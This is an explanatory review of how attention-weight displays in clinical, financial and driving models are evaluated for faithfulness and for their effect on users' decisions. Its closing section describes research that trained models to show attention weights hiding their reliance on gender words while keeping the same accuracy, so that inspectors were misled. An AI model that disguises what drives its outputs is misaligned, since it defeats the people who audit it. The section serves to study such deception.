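# Evaluating the practical utility of attention-based interpretable models in healthcare, finance and autonomous systems

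## What attention-based models show their users

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that sets how much each part of the input counts towards the output. The parts may be words in a clinical note, visits in a patient's history, patches of a microscope slide, days in a price series or regions of a camera frame. It gives each part an attention weight between 0 and 1. Because the model computes these weights anyway, developers in medicine, finance and driving often display them as highlighted words, a table or a heatmap (an overlay that colours parts of an image, text or record by their importance). The display serves as the system's interpretability layer, the part meant to show users why the model gave its output. Evaluators need to test whether the display does this and, separately, whether seeing it helps a doctor, an analyst or a safety engineer make better decisions.

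### From scores to weights

The mechanism first computes a score, which can be any number, for every part of the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so the weights sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each part's weight by its value vector, a list of numbers that encodes the part's content, and adds up the results.

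*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, puts the whole operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q holds the queries (vectors for whatever the model is currently working out), K holds one key vector per part of the input, and V holds the value vectors. Multiplying a query by a key gives the score. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the length of the key vectors, keeps scores from growing with that length. Other designs compute the score with a small neural network, but the softmax step stays the same.

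Attention weights are relative, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. They also cannot be negative, so users cannot tell from a weight alone whether an item counted for or against the prediction. An item's contribution to the output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. If the three value vectors in the example are the single numbers 1, 2 and 20, the weighted values are 0.67, 0.49 and 1.80. The part with the smallest weight then supplies most of the output, although a heatmap of the weights would leave it almost uncoloured.

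### Four displays

The designers of RETAIN, a model for patient records, took this last problem seriously. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes of the preceding 18 months, using 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN computes one softmax weight per visit, α, and a second set of weights per visit, β, which act on the individual coordinates of the visit's vector and can be negative. The visit weights, Choi and colleagues point out, tell the user which visit was influential but not why, since a visit may carry several codes. They therefore calculate a contribution for each code k in each visit j:

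$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W(\beta_j\odot e_k)\,x_{j,k}$$

In this formula, x is the input (1 if the doctor recorded the code), e_k is the model's learned vector for the code, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W converts the result into a score for heart failure. The user sees a timeline, with visits along the horizontal axis and each code plotted above or below zero by its contribution to the score. For one patient in the test set, old skin complaints were close to zero, while recent codes for irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary disease were well above it. The predicted risk was 0.2474. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record, they appeared below zero and the predicted risk fell to 0.2165.

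That timeline is more informative than a row of weights, and RETAIN still separated cases from controls about as well as an ordinary recurrent network (an area under the curve of 0.8705 against 0.8706). But the formula holds α and β fixed, whereas in the running model both depend on the codes. Adding the two drugs also shrank the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit. A clinician who reads a code's height on the chart as the amount the risk would change without that code will get the wrong number.

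Pathology displays stay closer to the raw weights. A digitised biopsy slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into patches, and usually only the slide as a whole has a diagnosis attached. Learning from such bags of unlabelled items with one label per bag goes by the name of multiple instance learning. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, pooled the patches by a softmax-weighted average and classified the average. On 100 colon tissue images this reached an accuracy of 0.904, against 0.860 for a plain average. To draw the heatmap, they multiplied each patch by its weight, so that heavily weighted patches stay bright and the rest go dark. Before doing so they rescaled the weights within the image:

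$$a'_k=\frac{a_k-\min(a)}{\max(a)-\min(a)}$$

The rescaling is easy to overlook, but it changes what the colours mean. It always sets the highest weight in an image to 1 and the lowest to 0, however close the original weights were. In an image of 600 patches, the average weight is about 0.0017. If the weights ranged only from 0.0016 to 0.0018, the picture would still range from black to full brightness. Even a healthy slide would therefore have a patch at full brightness. The colours rank patches within one image, but do not show how much disease is present or how one slide compares with another.

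This pooling method remains in use. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2026) shows a lung-cancer slide coloured from blue to red by attention score beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour, and reports a notable overlap. This is a single slide, and the overlap is evidence that the map looks right to an expert.

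Forecasting models can weigh both input variables and points in time. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model that predicts several future steps at once, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) lists it among the representative interpretable forecasters. A standard transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own version of the value vectors, so the weights from different heads refer to different quantities. The Temporal Fusion Transformer instead uses one set of values for all heads and averages their weights. It also has separate softmax weights over the input variables at each time step, because attention over time steps does not show the user which variable mattered on a given day.

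This model gives its users three things. The first is a table of variable importance, with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each variable's weight over the test data. For grocery sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324 among the past inputs, and national holidays had the highest median among the future inputs, at 0.220. The second is a curve of average attention by past time step, which showed daily peaks for electricity use. The third is a flag for unusual periods, which marks dates when the attention pattern's distance from the average pattern exceeds 0.3. For the S&P 500 share index, the flagged dates fell around periods of high volatility such as the 2008 crisis.

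An analyst should account for the softmax when reading these outputs. In the stock-volatility data, the table gives the market's region a weight of 1.000 because region was the only fixed input, and softmax over a single item always returns 1. The attention curve for the same data was roughly flat. The flags look more useful, but Lim and colleagues drew them over the training period, 2001 to 2015, where the volatility is already plain from the price data, so the flags are not evidence that a risk manager would have learned anything sooner.

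Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict steering from a front camera. The network divides each frame into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell a weight. It keeps the 200 weighted vectors side by side instead of summing them, which improved its predictions. Software then enlarges and blurs the grid of weights and lays it over the video, with red for the highest weights, so viewers see coloured patches over lane markings, guardrails and cars ahead.

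Kim and Canny tested those patches by grouping the weights into blobs, blanking out each blob in the image and measuring whether the steering prediction got worse. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, and they removed these from the map shown to the user. They explain that attention has to pass on everything that might matter, such as bushes at a spot where road signs often stand, and that later layers discard most of it. A high weight therefore means that the information was passed on, but not necessarily that the network used it. The look of such maps also varies between systems. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) applied plain visual attention to another driving network and described the resulting maps as "vague and verbose".

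### Explanations that use gradients or no attention at all

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when some number in the model or its input changes slightly. Combining it with attention corrects for items that receive a large weight but barely move the output. In a transformer, a developer can multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and display the product. RETAIN's contributions also combine attention with gradients, because with α and β held fixed, the score is a linear function of the input codes, and the coefficient on each code is its gradient. Vendors may use "attention heatmap" for either raw weights or weights adjusted for effect, so results for one kind of heatmap need not hold for the other.

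Several popular explanation methods need no attention mechanism. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model that approximates those predictions near the original case. A doctor might see "sneeze" and "headache" marked as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. *Grad-CAM* (2016) draws a coarse heatmap of an image from the gradients that reach the network's last convolutional layer.

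A Grad-CAM heatmap and an attention heatmap can look identical on a screen, which is a good reason to check exactly what the participants in any study saw. No single method is best everywhere. Lim and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP, in their usual form, ignore the order of events in a time series. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that different audiences need different explanations, because a doctor may want to see similar patients, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and a regulator wants to understand the system as a whole. Highlighting parts of one input does not meet any of these needs very directly.

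### What it means for a display to be good

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model works. Researchers had already disputed whether attention weights explain predictions, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea that attention is trustworthy by design. They argue that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked.

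Explanation quality is a wider term that covers how well an explanation scores on faithfulness, plausibility, stability or user ratings. Decision quality is how good the user's final decisions are, measured by accuracy, cost, time or outcome. The two may often improve together, but this isn't guaranteed.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented heatmap for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, yet users will tend to trust the sensible-looking maps and doubt the silly ones, and their decisions will improve.

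An implausible display can also be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation is absurd as an account of religion, but it is what an engineer needs when deciding whether to release the classifier. Conversely, a faithful and plausible heatmap adds little if it marks only what the user has already found, such as a tumour that a pathologist has already outlined.

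In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close the test comes to real use. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want explanations written by people as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or saying what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal measure, such as how few features it uses.

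A test without people suits a method that is still immature, or one whose measure earlier experiments with people have already validated. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure. But only the first level, application-grounded evaluation, tests the decision that the display is supposed to improve, and researchers seldom carry it out. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes such evaluation as rare in its field because it takes time and has to fit each application. The evidence for the four designs above consists of a worked example of one patient, a comparison with labelled tissue, some charts of forecasting data and a masking test. None of it comes from an experiment in which users made decisions.

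Even an experiment with real users can overstate the benefit of an attention display if it doesn't separate the display's effect from that of the prediction. Suppose cardiologists choose the right follow-up for 70 of 100 patients unaided, for 80 when they see a model's risk score, and for 80 when they also see a timeline of what contributed to the score. The timeline led to no more correct choices than the score alone, but a study that compared only the first and last conditions would report the improvement as a benefit of the explanation. The practical utility of an attention display is the gain in decision quality, or in another stated goal, from adding it to the prediction.

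## Stating what the explanation should improve

A hospital cannot test a vendor's claim that a heart-failure model is interpretable unless the vendor states what the explanation should improve. For example, the vendor could claim that "cardiologists deciding whom to refer for a heart scan will make at least two more correct decisions per 100 patients with the record, the model's risk score and a timeline of contributions than with the record and score alone." This names the user, the decision, the information already available, the comparison and the measure. If the vendor leaves out the measure, it can report that the cardiologists were satisfied even if their accuracy did not improve.

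Researchers seldom state precisely what an explanation should improve. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the team's own reading in 88% of 25 spot checks. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 58.8% named greater trust as a main goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider "helps trust" too vague and want authors to make claims that an experiment could refute. Trust is also a risky target because a display that raises trust in a bad model does harm.

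Study participants also need a clear task. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) reviewed 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions when using AI predictions. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best choice. If researchers do not tell clinicians how to weigh a missed tumour against a needless biopsy, and then score them on accuracy alone, a cautious clinician who orders extra biopsies will look biased, although she was solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind. Hullman and colleagues also judge a choice by the information available at the time, so taking an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

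### What the explanation is for

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items that developers of clinical systems should report, starting with the purpose of the explanation. The purpose determines what evidence the developer needs. If the purpose is to improve decisions on individual cases, the developer needs cases with known answers and two groups of users who see the same prediction, with only one group also seeing the explanation. The explanation must also be relevant to something the user can do. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of a long hospital stay, which indicates a higher risk that a patient will deteriorate but gives the clinician nothing to act on.

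An explanation can also save time without making decisions more accurate. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to look for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. With the model's prediction and confidence, they took 15.9 seconds per image and were right 75.8% of the time. When the screen also showed boxes around suspicious regions, they took 11.7 seconds and were right 78.6% of the time. The boxes came from a map of local evidence built into the model, not from attention weights, and three of the six readers co-wrote the paper. Still, the result is much stronger evidence of a gain in speed than of a gain in accuracy. Explanations do not always save time. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from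 scans took 17.2 seconds without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A claim about speed should state how much accuracy the user may lose. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers took 164 seconds per case with AI and 228 without it. They found more aneurysms with AI, but the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. Measuring only reading time would not have shown this fall. The fall was not statistically significant, however, and the study compared AI with no AI.

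Engineers looking for faults in a model need a different test, because accuracy on held-out data can hide those faults. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how often engineers find it with and without the explanation, and how often they report a fault in a sound model.

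*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. The heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to one version of the ideal answer, yet participants did not convincingly reject the faulty model. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) scored the output of a fault-finding program on models that had learned four planted patterns as shortcuts. The program described three of the patterns clearly and the fourth too loosely, and it raised no false alarms. This result is promising, but it does not show that engineers would act on the program's output. Engineers also may not know what to look for, a harder case that *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines.

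Finally, an explanation may serve the person affected by a decision, whether or not the law requires one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to change, while one who contests the refusal believes it was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds justification, which concerns the use of the model itself.

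A lender offering recourse should check whether applicants who follow its advice get the loan and repay it. Attention weights are a poor basis for such advice because they are never negative, so they don't show whether a factor helped or hurt the application. An applicant contesting a refusal needs evidence that this particular decision was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations cannot supply it. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval. That suggests an error somewhere among similar cases, but the refusal itself may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger grounds for contesting a decision: wrong data about the applicant, neglected evidence that would overturn the decision, and conflicting predictions from models that are equally well supported. An evaluation should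 then test whether people who were wrongly refused get the decision reversed more often when they have this information.

### How much there is to gain

Even a well-stated improvement may be out of reach if users already do nearly as well as the information allows. To check this, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) compares people with a rational agent, an imaginary reasoner who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each outcome, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

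One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The numbers here are invented. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0 and no biopsy scores 0.5, and 30% of patients have the disease. If the reasoner knows only that percentage, the best possible score is the baseline:

$$R_{\varnothing}=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

Here a is the action, s is the true state of the patient and u is the score. A biopsy for everyone would average 0.30 and a biopsy for no one 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. Once the reasoner sees some information V about each patient, the best possible average is the rational-agent benchmark:

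$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid V=v]\Big]$$

Suppose the patient's features X, such as scans and test results, single out 30% of patients with an 80% risk. The risk for everyone else is then just under 9%. The reasoner performs biopsies on the high-risk group only and scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. The difference from the baseline is the theoretic value of explanation:

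$$\Delta_{E}=R_X-R_{\varnothing}=0.59-0.50=0.09$$

This formula gives the most that any explanation could contribute by helping someone use the features. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this limit is set by the task, so switching from one kind of heatmap to another will not raise it. If the limit is close to zero, researchers should test their display on a different task.

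Clinicians do not start from the baseline, however. The human-complementary value counts only what their decisions without the explanation, written Aᴴ, have left unused:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}}=R_X-R_{A^H}$$

The last term is the score the rational agent would reach from the clinicians' decisions alone. If clinicians who see the prediction already score 0.57, and the rational agent could not score higher using their decisions, the explanation can add at most 0.02. Among 1,000 patients, a score of 0.57 could mean that the clinicians biopsied about 233 of the 300 high-risk patients and nobody else. A perfect explanation would lead them to biopsy the other 67 as well. A hospital that would pay for the display only if it raised the score by 0.05 can reject it without running a trial.

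The behavioural value is the gain that people actually achieve:

$$\Delta_{\text{behav}}=B-B_{\neg E}$$

B is the average score of people who see the features, the prediction and the explanation. B with the subscript ¬E is the average score of people in a prediction-only arm, who see everything except the explanation. In the biopsy example, a behavioural value of 0.01 would be half of the available value. A very large behavioural value can be a warning. For example, clinicians who biopsied every patient would score 0.30. If a heatmap raised their score to 0.50, the gain of 0.20 would exceed the theoretic value of 0.09, but telling them how rare the disease is could have achieved the same gain.

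### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction is worth nothing to a rational agent who already has both. Write Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation. The result is

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one set of information from another without knowing anything more about the true state, the derived set cannot support better decisions. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can compute Z and add it to them, and anyone who has all three can discard Z. Each set can therefore be produced from the other, so they must be equally useful. The same follows from the probabilities:

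$$p(x,\hat{y},z\mid s)=\mathbf{1}[z=E(x,\hat{y})]\;p(x,\hat{y}\mid s)$$

The factor in bold is 1 if z is the explanation that the method E gives for this case and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on s, so it cancels out when the reasoner applies Bayes' rule. If the reasoner estimated a patient's risk at 80% before seeing the heatmap, the estimate is still 80% afterwards. The proof covers attention displays because a trained model computes its attention weights from the input. It would not cover a display that added new information, such as a test result missing from the record.

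Real clinicians may still benefit, because they do not use the features perfectly. Guo and colleagues describe people who in effect receive a blurred version of the features, perhaps because they have no time to read 18 months of records. A timeline that highlights an old diagnosis of valve disease could help them even though the diagnosis was already in the records. Other people understand the risks but choose inconsistently. They may use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is right, for example by checking whether the highlighted regions match their own reasoning. That helps only if strange highlights tend to accompany wrong predictions. A person who knows nothing about the task or the model cannot make this check, and gains nothing unless the explanation states how likely the prediction is to be correct. These ideas are theoretical, and experiments are needed to show whether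 a given display helps in any of these ways.

### Estimates from existing data

Guo and colleagues estimated the human-complementary value for a version of the biopsy problem with real chest X-rays. They used blood tests to identify patients with heart dysfunction, and rules applied to the written radiology reports as a substitute for doctors' decisions. The X-rays offered about 0.12 beyond what those decisions had used. LIME and SHAP heatmaps and examples of similar patients offered little by themselves, so most of the potential lay in helping doctors read the image. The estimate measures only the room for improvement, because no doctor saw an explanation or made a biopsy decision.

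They also reanalysed two experiments with written reviews. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and their unaided judgements were little better than the baseline. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10, examples of similar reviews raised it by 0.08, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07. The confidence interval for the random heatmaps overlaps the other two, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

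In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations, including some written by experts, could add almost nothing to what participants could already do. The effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure before the study began. That is plausible, but they already knew the results and had only two experiments. They also cite a meta-analysis to support the view that explanations seldom improve decisions.

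All these limits depend on how the analyst groups the data. Every X-ray is different, so a reasoner who had seen one outcome for each would memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into clusters and rejecting any clustering that performs noticeably worse on held-out data. But clustering discards detail, and they warn that participants who see the original material may outperform a limit calculated from clusters. Participants in the hotel and product review experiments read the full text, so they could in principle exceed the limits estimated for those experiments.

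### Disputed scores and private knowledge

The answer also depends on the scores, which people may disagree about. For example, doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one. If a successful biopsy scores 1 and a needless one scores 0, the score for no biopsy equals the risk above which a biopsy is worthwhile. When that score is 0.3, the features in the invented example are worth 0.15. They are worth 0.09 at 0.5, 0.03 at 0.7, and nothing from 0.8 upwards, because no patient's risk is then high enough to justify the procedure. An earlier version of the paper, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), gave a successful biopsy 0, no biopsy −10 and a needless biopsy −100. With those scores, a biopsy is worthwhile only above a 90% risk, and an explanation could add nothing for the same patients.

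Guo and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the calculation for every threshold μ and keep the lowest value:

$$\text{robust-}\Delta_E=\min_{\mu\in[0,1]}\left(R_X^{u_\mu}-R_{\varnothing}^{u_\mu}\right)$$

This is stricter than it looks. In the biopsy example, the minimum is zero because nobody should have a biopsy at a threshold of 0.9, whatever the features show. A hospital would learn more by first agreeing on a range that its clinicians can defend, such as scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the minimum is 0.03.

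Clinicians may also know things that are missing from the data, such as how ill a patient looks or what a relative said. The proof still holds for a rational agent with this knowledge, but 0.59 is no longer the best possible score. Guo and colleagues check for such knowledge by adding the clinicians' decisions to the features. If the rational agent scores higher with them, that score becomes the benchmark. The check can detect private knowledge only if that knowledge influenced the clinicians' decisions.

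*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) argues that such knowledge must also change the best action to be valuable. In the biopsy example, a detail that moves a patient's risk from 80% to 90% improves the forecast but leads to the same biopsy, while one that moves it from 80% to 40% spares the patient the procedure. An explanation can help even if it gives little information about the disease. Guo and colleagues observe that a sign of low model reliability may be more useful than a more informative signal if it prompts people to use their private knowledge.

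## Testing whether the weights reflect what the model used

A vendor that presents attention weights as the reasons for a prediction can test them on the model before recruiting any users. These tests are necessary because, as the earlier example showed, a part's weight is not the amount it contributes to the output. With the same weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 but values of 0.1, 2 and 1, the part with the largest weight contributes the least. The first part adds 0.07 to the output, the second 0.49 (its unrounded weight is 0.245) and the third 0.09, for a total of 0.65.

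An evaluator would start by comparing the attention weights with other measures of importance, and then look for different weights that leave the prediction unchanged. The evaluator would next retrain the model to see whether the weights stay the same, and remove inputs to see whether the prediction falls.

### Comparing the weights with gradients and deletions

The first test detects weights that rank the inputs differently from their effect on the prediction. Evaluators usually measure that effect by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, or by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the prediction moves. Kendall's τ then compares two rankings by checking every pair of words:

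$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the example, the weights rank the parts first, second, third, while the contributions rank them second, third, first. They agree on the order of one pair and disagree on two, so τ is −0.33.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran this comparison on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before the attention layer weighs the words. The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08, for newsgroup posts about sport, to 0.47, for hospital discharge summaries without a diabetes code. Even at 0.47, the two rankings disagree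 on the order of about a quarter of word pairs. Comparing the weights with deletions gave similar averages, from 0.05 to 0.44.

The weights agreed much more closely with gradients in a simpler model that processes each word separately, where τ ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM weakens this agreement by mixing information between words. A word's vector may also describe its neighbours by the time it reaches the attention layer, but the heatmap colours only the word itself.

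Clinical text has the same problem. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) used notes from intensive-care patients and from 7,174 people who had hip or knee surgery. Across five tasks, including readmission and death within a year, the average τ was between 0.24 and 0.49 for the BiLSTM and between 0.55 and 0.89 for the simpler model. Attention greatly improved the BiLSTM's predictions. For readmission, the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) rose from 0.63 to 0.71. But logistic regression on word counts reached 0.70, and its coefficients have a clear meaning and a sign, so a hospital choosing between models of this kind could have used the one that is easier to interpret with almost no loss of accuracy.

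A low τ does not prove that the weights fail to reflect what the model used, since gradients and deletions are imperfect measures too. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this and note that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise to τ. But they reply that gradients and deletions generally agree with each other much better than either agrees with the weights, which noise alone would not explain.

The imperfections can be serious in data that change over time. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to predictions of circulatory failure at five-minute intervals. In two patients who were already in failure, the gradient and deletion maps changed markedly from one step to the next, although five minutes should make little difference to such a patient. Some maps also gave importance to measurements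 taken after the prediction. Two patients are a small sample, but an evaluator with similar records should check that the comparison measures are steady before using them to judge the weights.

### Searching for other weights that give the same prediction

Suppose the weights in the example were 0.39, 0 and 0.61. The output would still be 0.65, but the part that originally contributed most would have no weight. The second test is to search for alternative weights like these. If they are easy to find, the heatmap is only one of many that fit the prediction.

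Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha},\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha})-\hat{y}(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

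Here α is the original set of weights, α̃ is the alternative and ŷ is the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

Many texts in the other datasets had alternatives close to the maximum of 0.69. The clearest exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where moving the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words identify the disease almost by themselves.

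Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected this second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, in a model that had learned to work with its own weights. An average film review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one number to match, which makes it unsurprising that alternatives exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, because attention may be an explanation without being the only one.

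"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes a simple check before any search for alternative attention weights: train the same model with equal weights on every word. On business and world news, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, and the paper concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes data, the gap was larger, with an F1 of 0.706 for equal weights and 0.775 for learned ones.

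To make the search fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while moving its weights as far away as possible. This worked on film reviews, where the second model's F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and the average JSD between their weights was 0.615. On diabetes, pushing the weights about equally far reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, which fits the exception that Jain and Wallace had found.

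Wiegreffe and Pinter then froze each set of weights and put it into a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark words that matter, they should help this network too.

| Frozen weights | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the second model | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped in both tasks, and on film reviews the second model's weights were worse than equal ones. So the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. This is weaker than faithfulness, because a word can be a good clue in general without having determined this model's output for this patient. The second model also shows that a network can predict just as well with quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that this should give pause to anyone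 who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

On clinical notes, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned weights with weights calculated from a logistic regression. The area under the curve fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery, and fell from 0.86 to 0.81 for classifying patients' conditions. They also found that alternative weights left most predictions unchanged in every type of model, including the simple one whose weights had agreed well with gradients. A model can therefore pass the gradient test and still fail this one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights changed by hand applies here too, but less strongly to models that Jain and colleagues trained with the regression weights from the start, which performed about as well as the originals.

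Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later found partial support for treating attention weights as explanations. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, they measured how much the vectors entering the attention layer reveal about the model's output. In a BiLSTM whose attention scores came from a small neural network, vectors with higher weights tended to be more informative. This pattern failed when the weights were close together, which is a particular concern for rescaled pathology heatmaps because their colours hide how close the weights are. The vectors also mix information from several words, so they need not correspond to the words that a display would highlight.

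### Models trained to show misleading weights

A developer can also produce misleading weights on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the models to rely on words such as "Ms." and "he". During training they added a penalty for attention to these words:

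$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-s)$$

In this formula, s is the total weight on the gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, that total fell from 50.3% to 0.08% in a BiLSTM, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A BiLSTM trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the manipulated model was still using them. The method also worked on BERT, a transformer with many attention heads, even when Pruthi and colleagues penalised the head that gave gender words the most weight. However, in a test with film reviews and distracting sentences, the penalty reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

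Three graduate students looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each model and said whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the original model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The original weights scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Three people are too few to establish how often users in general would be fooled, but an inspector who sees only the highlighting has no other evidence of what influenced the prediction.

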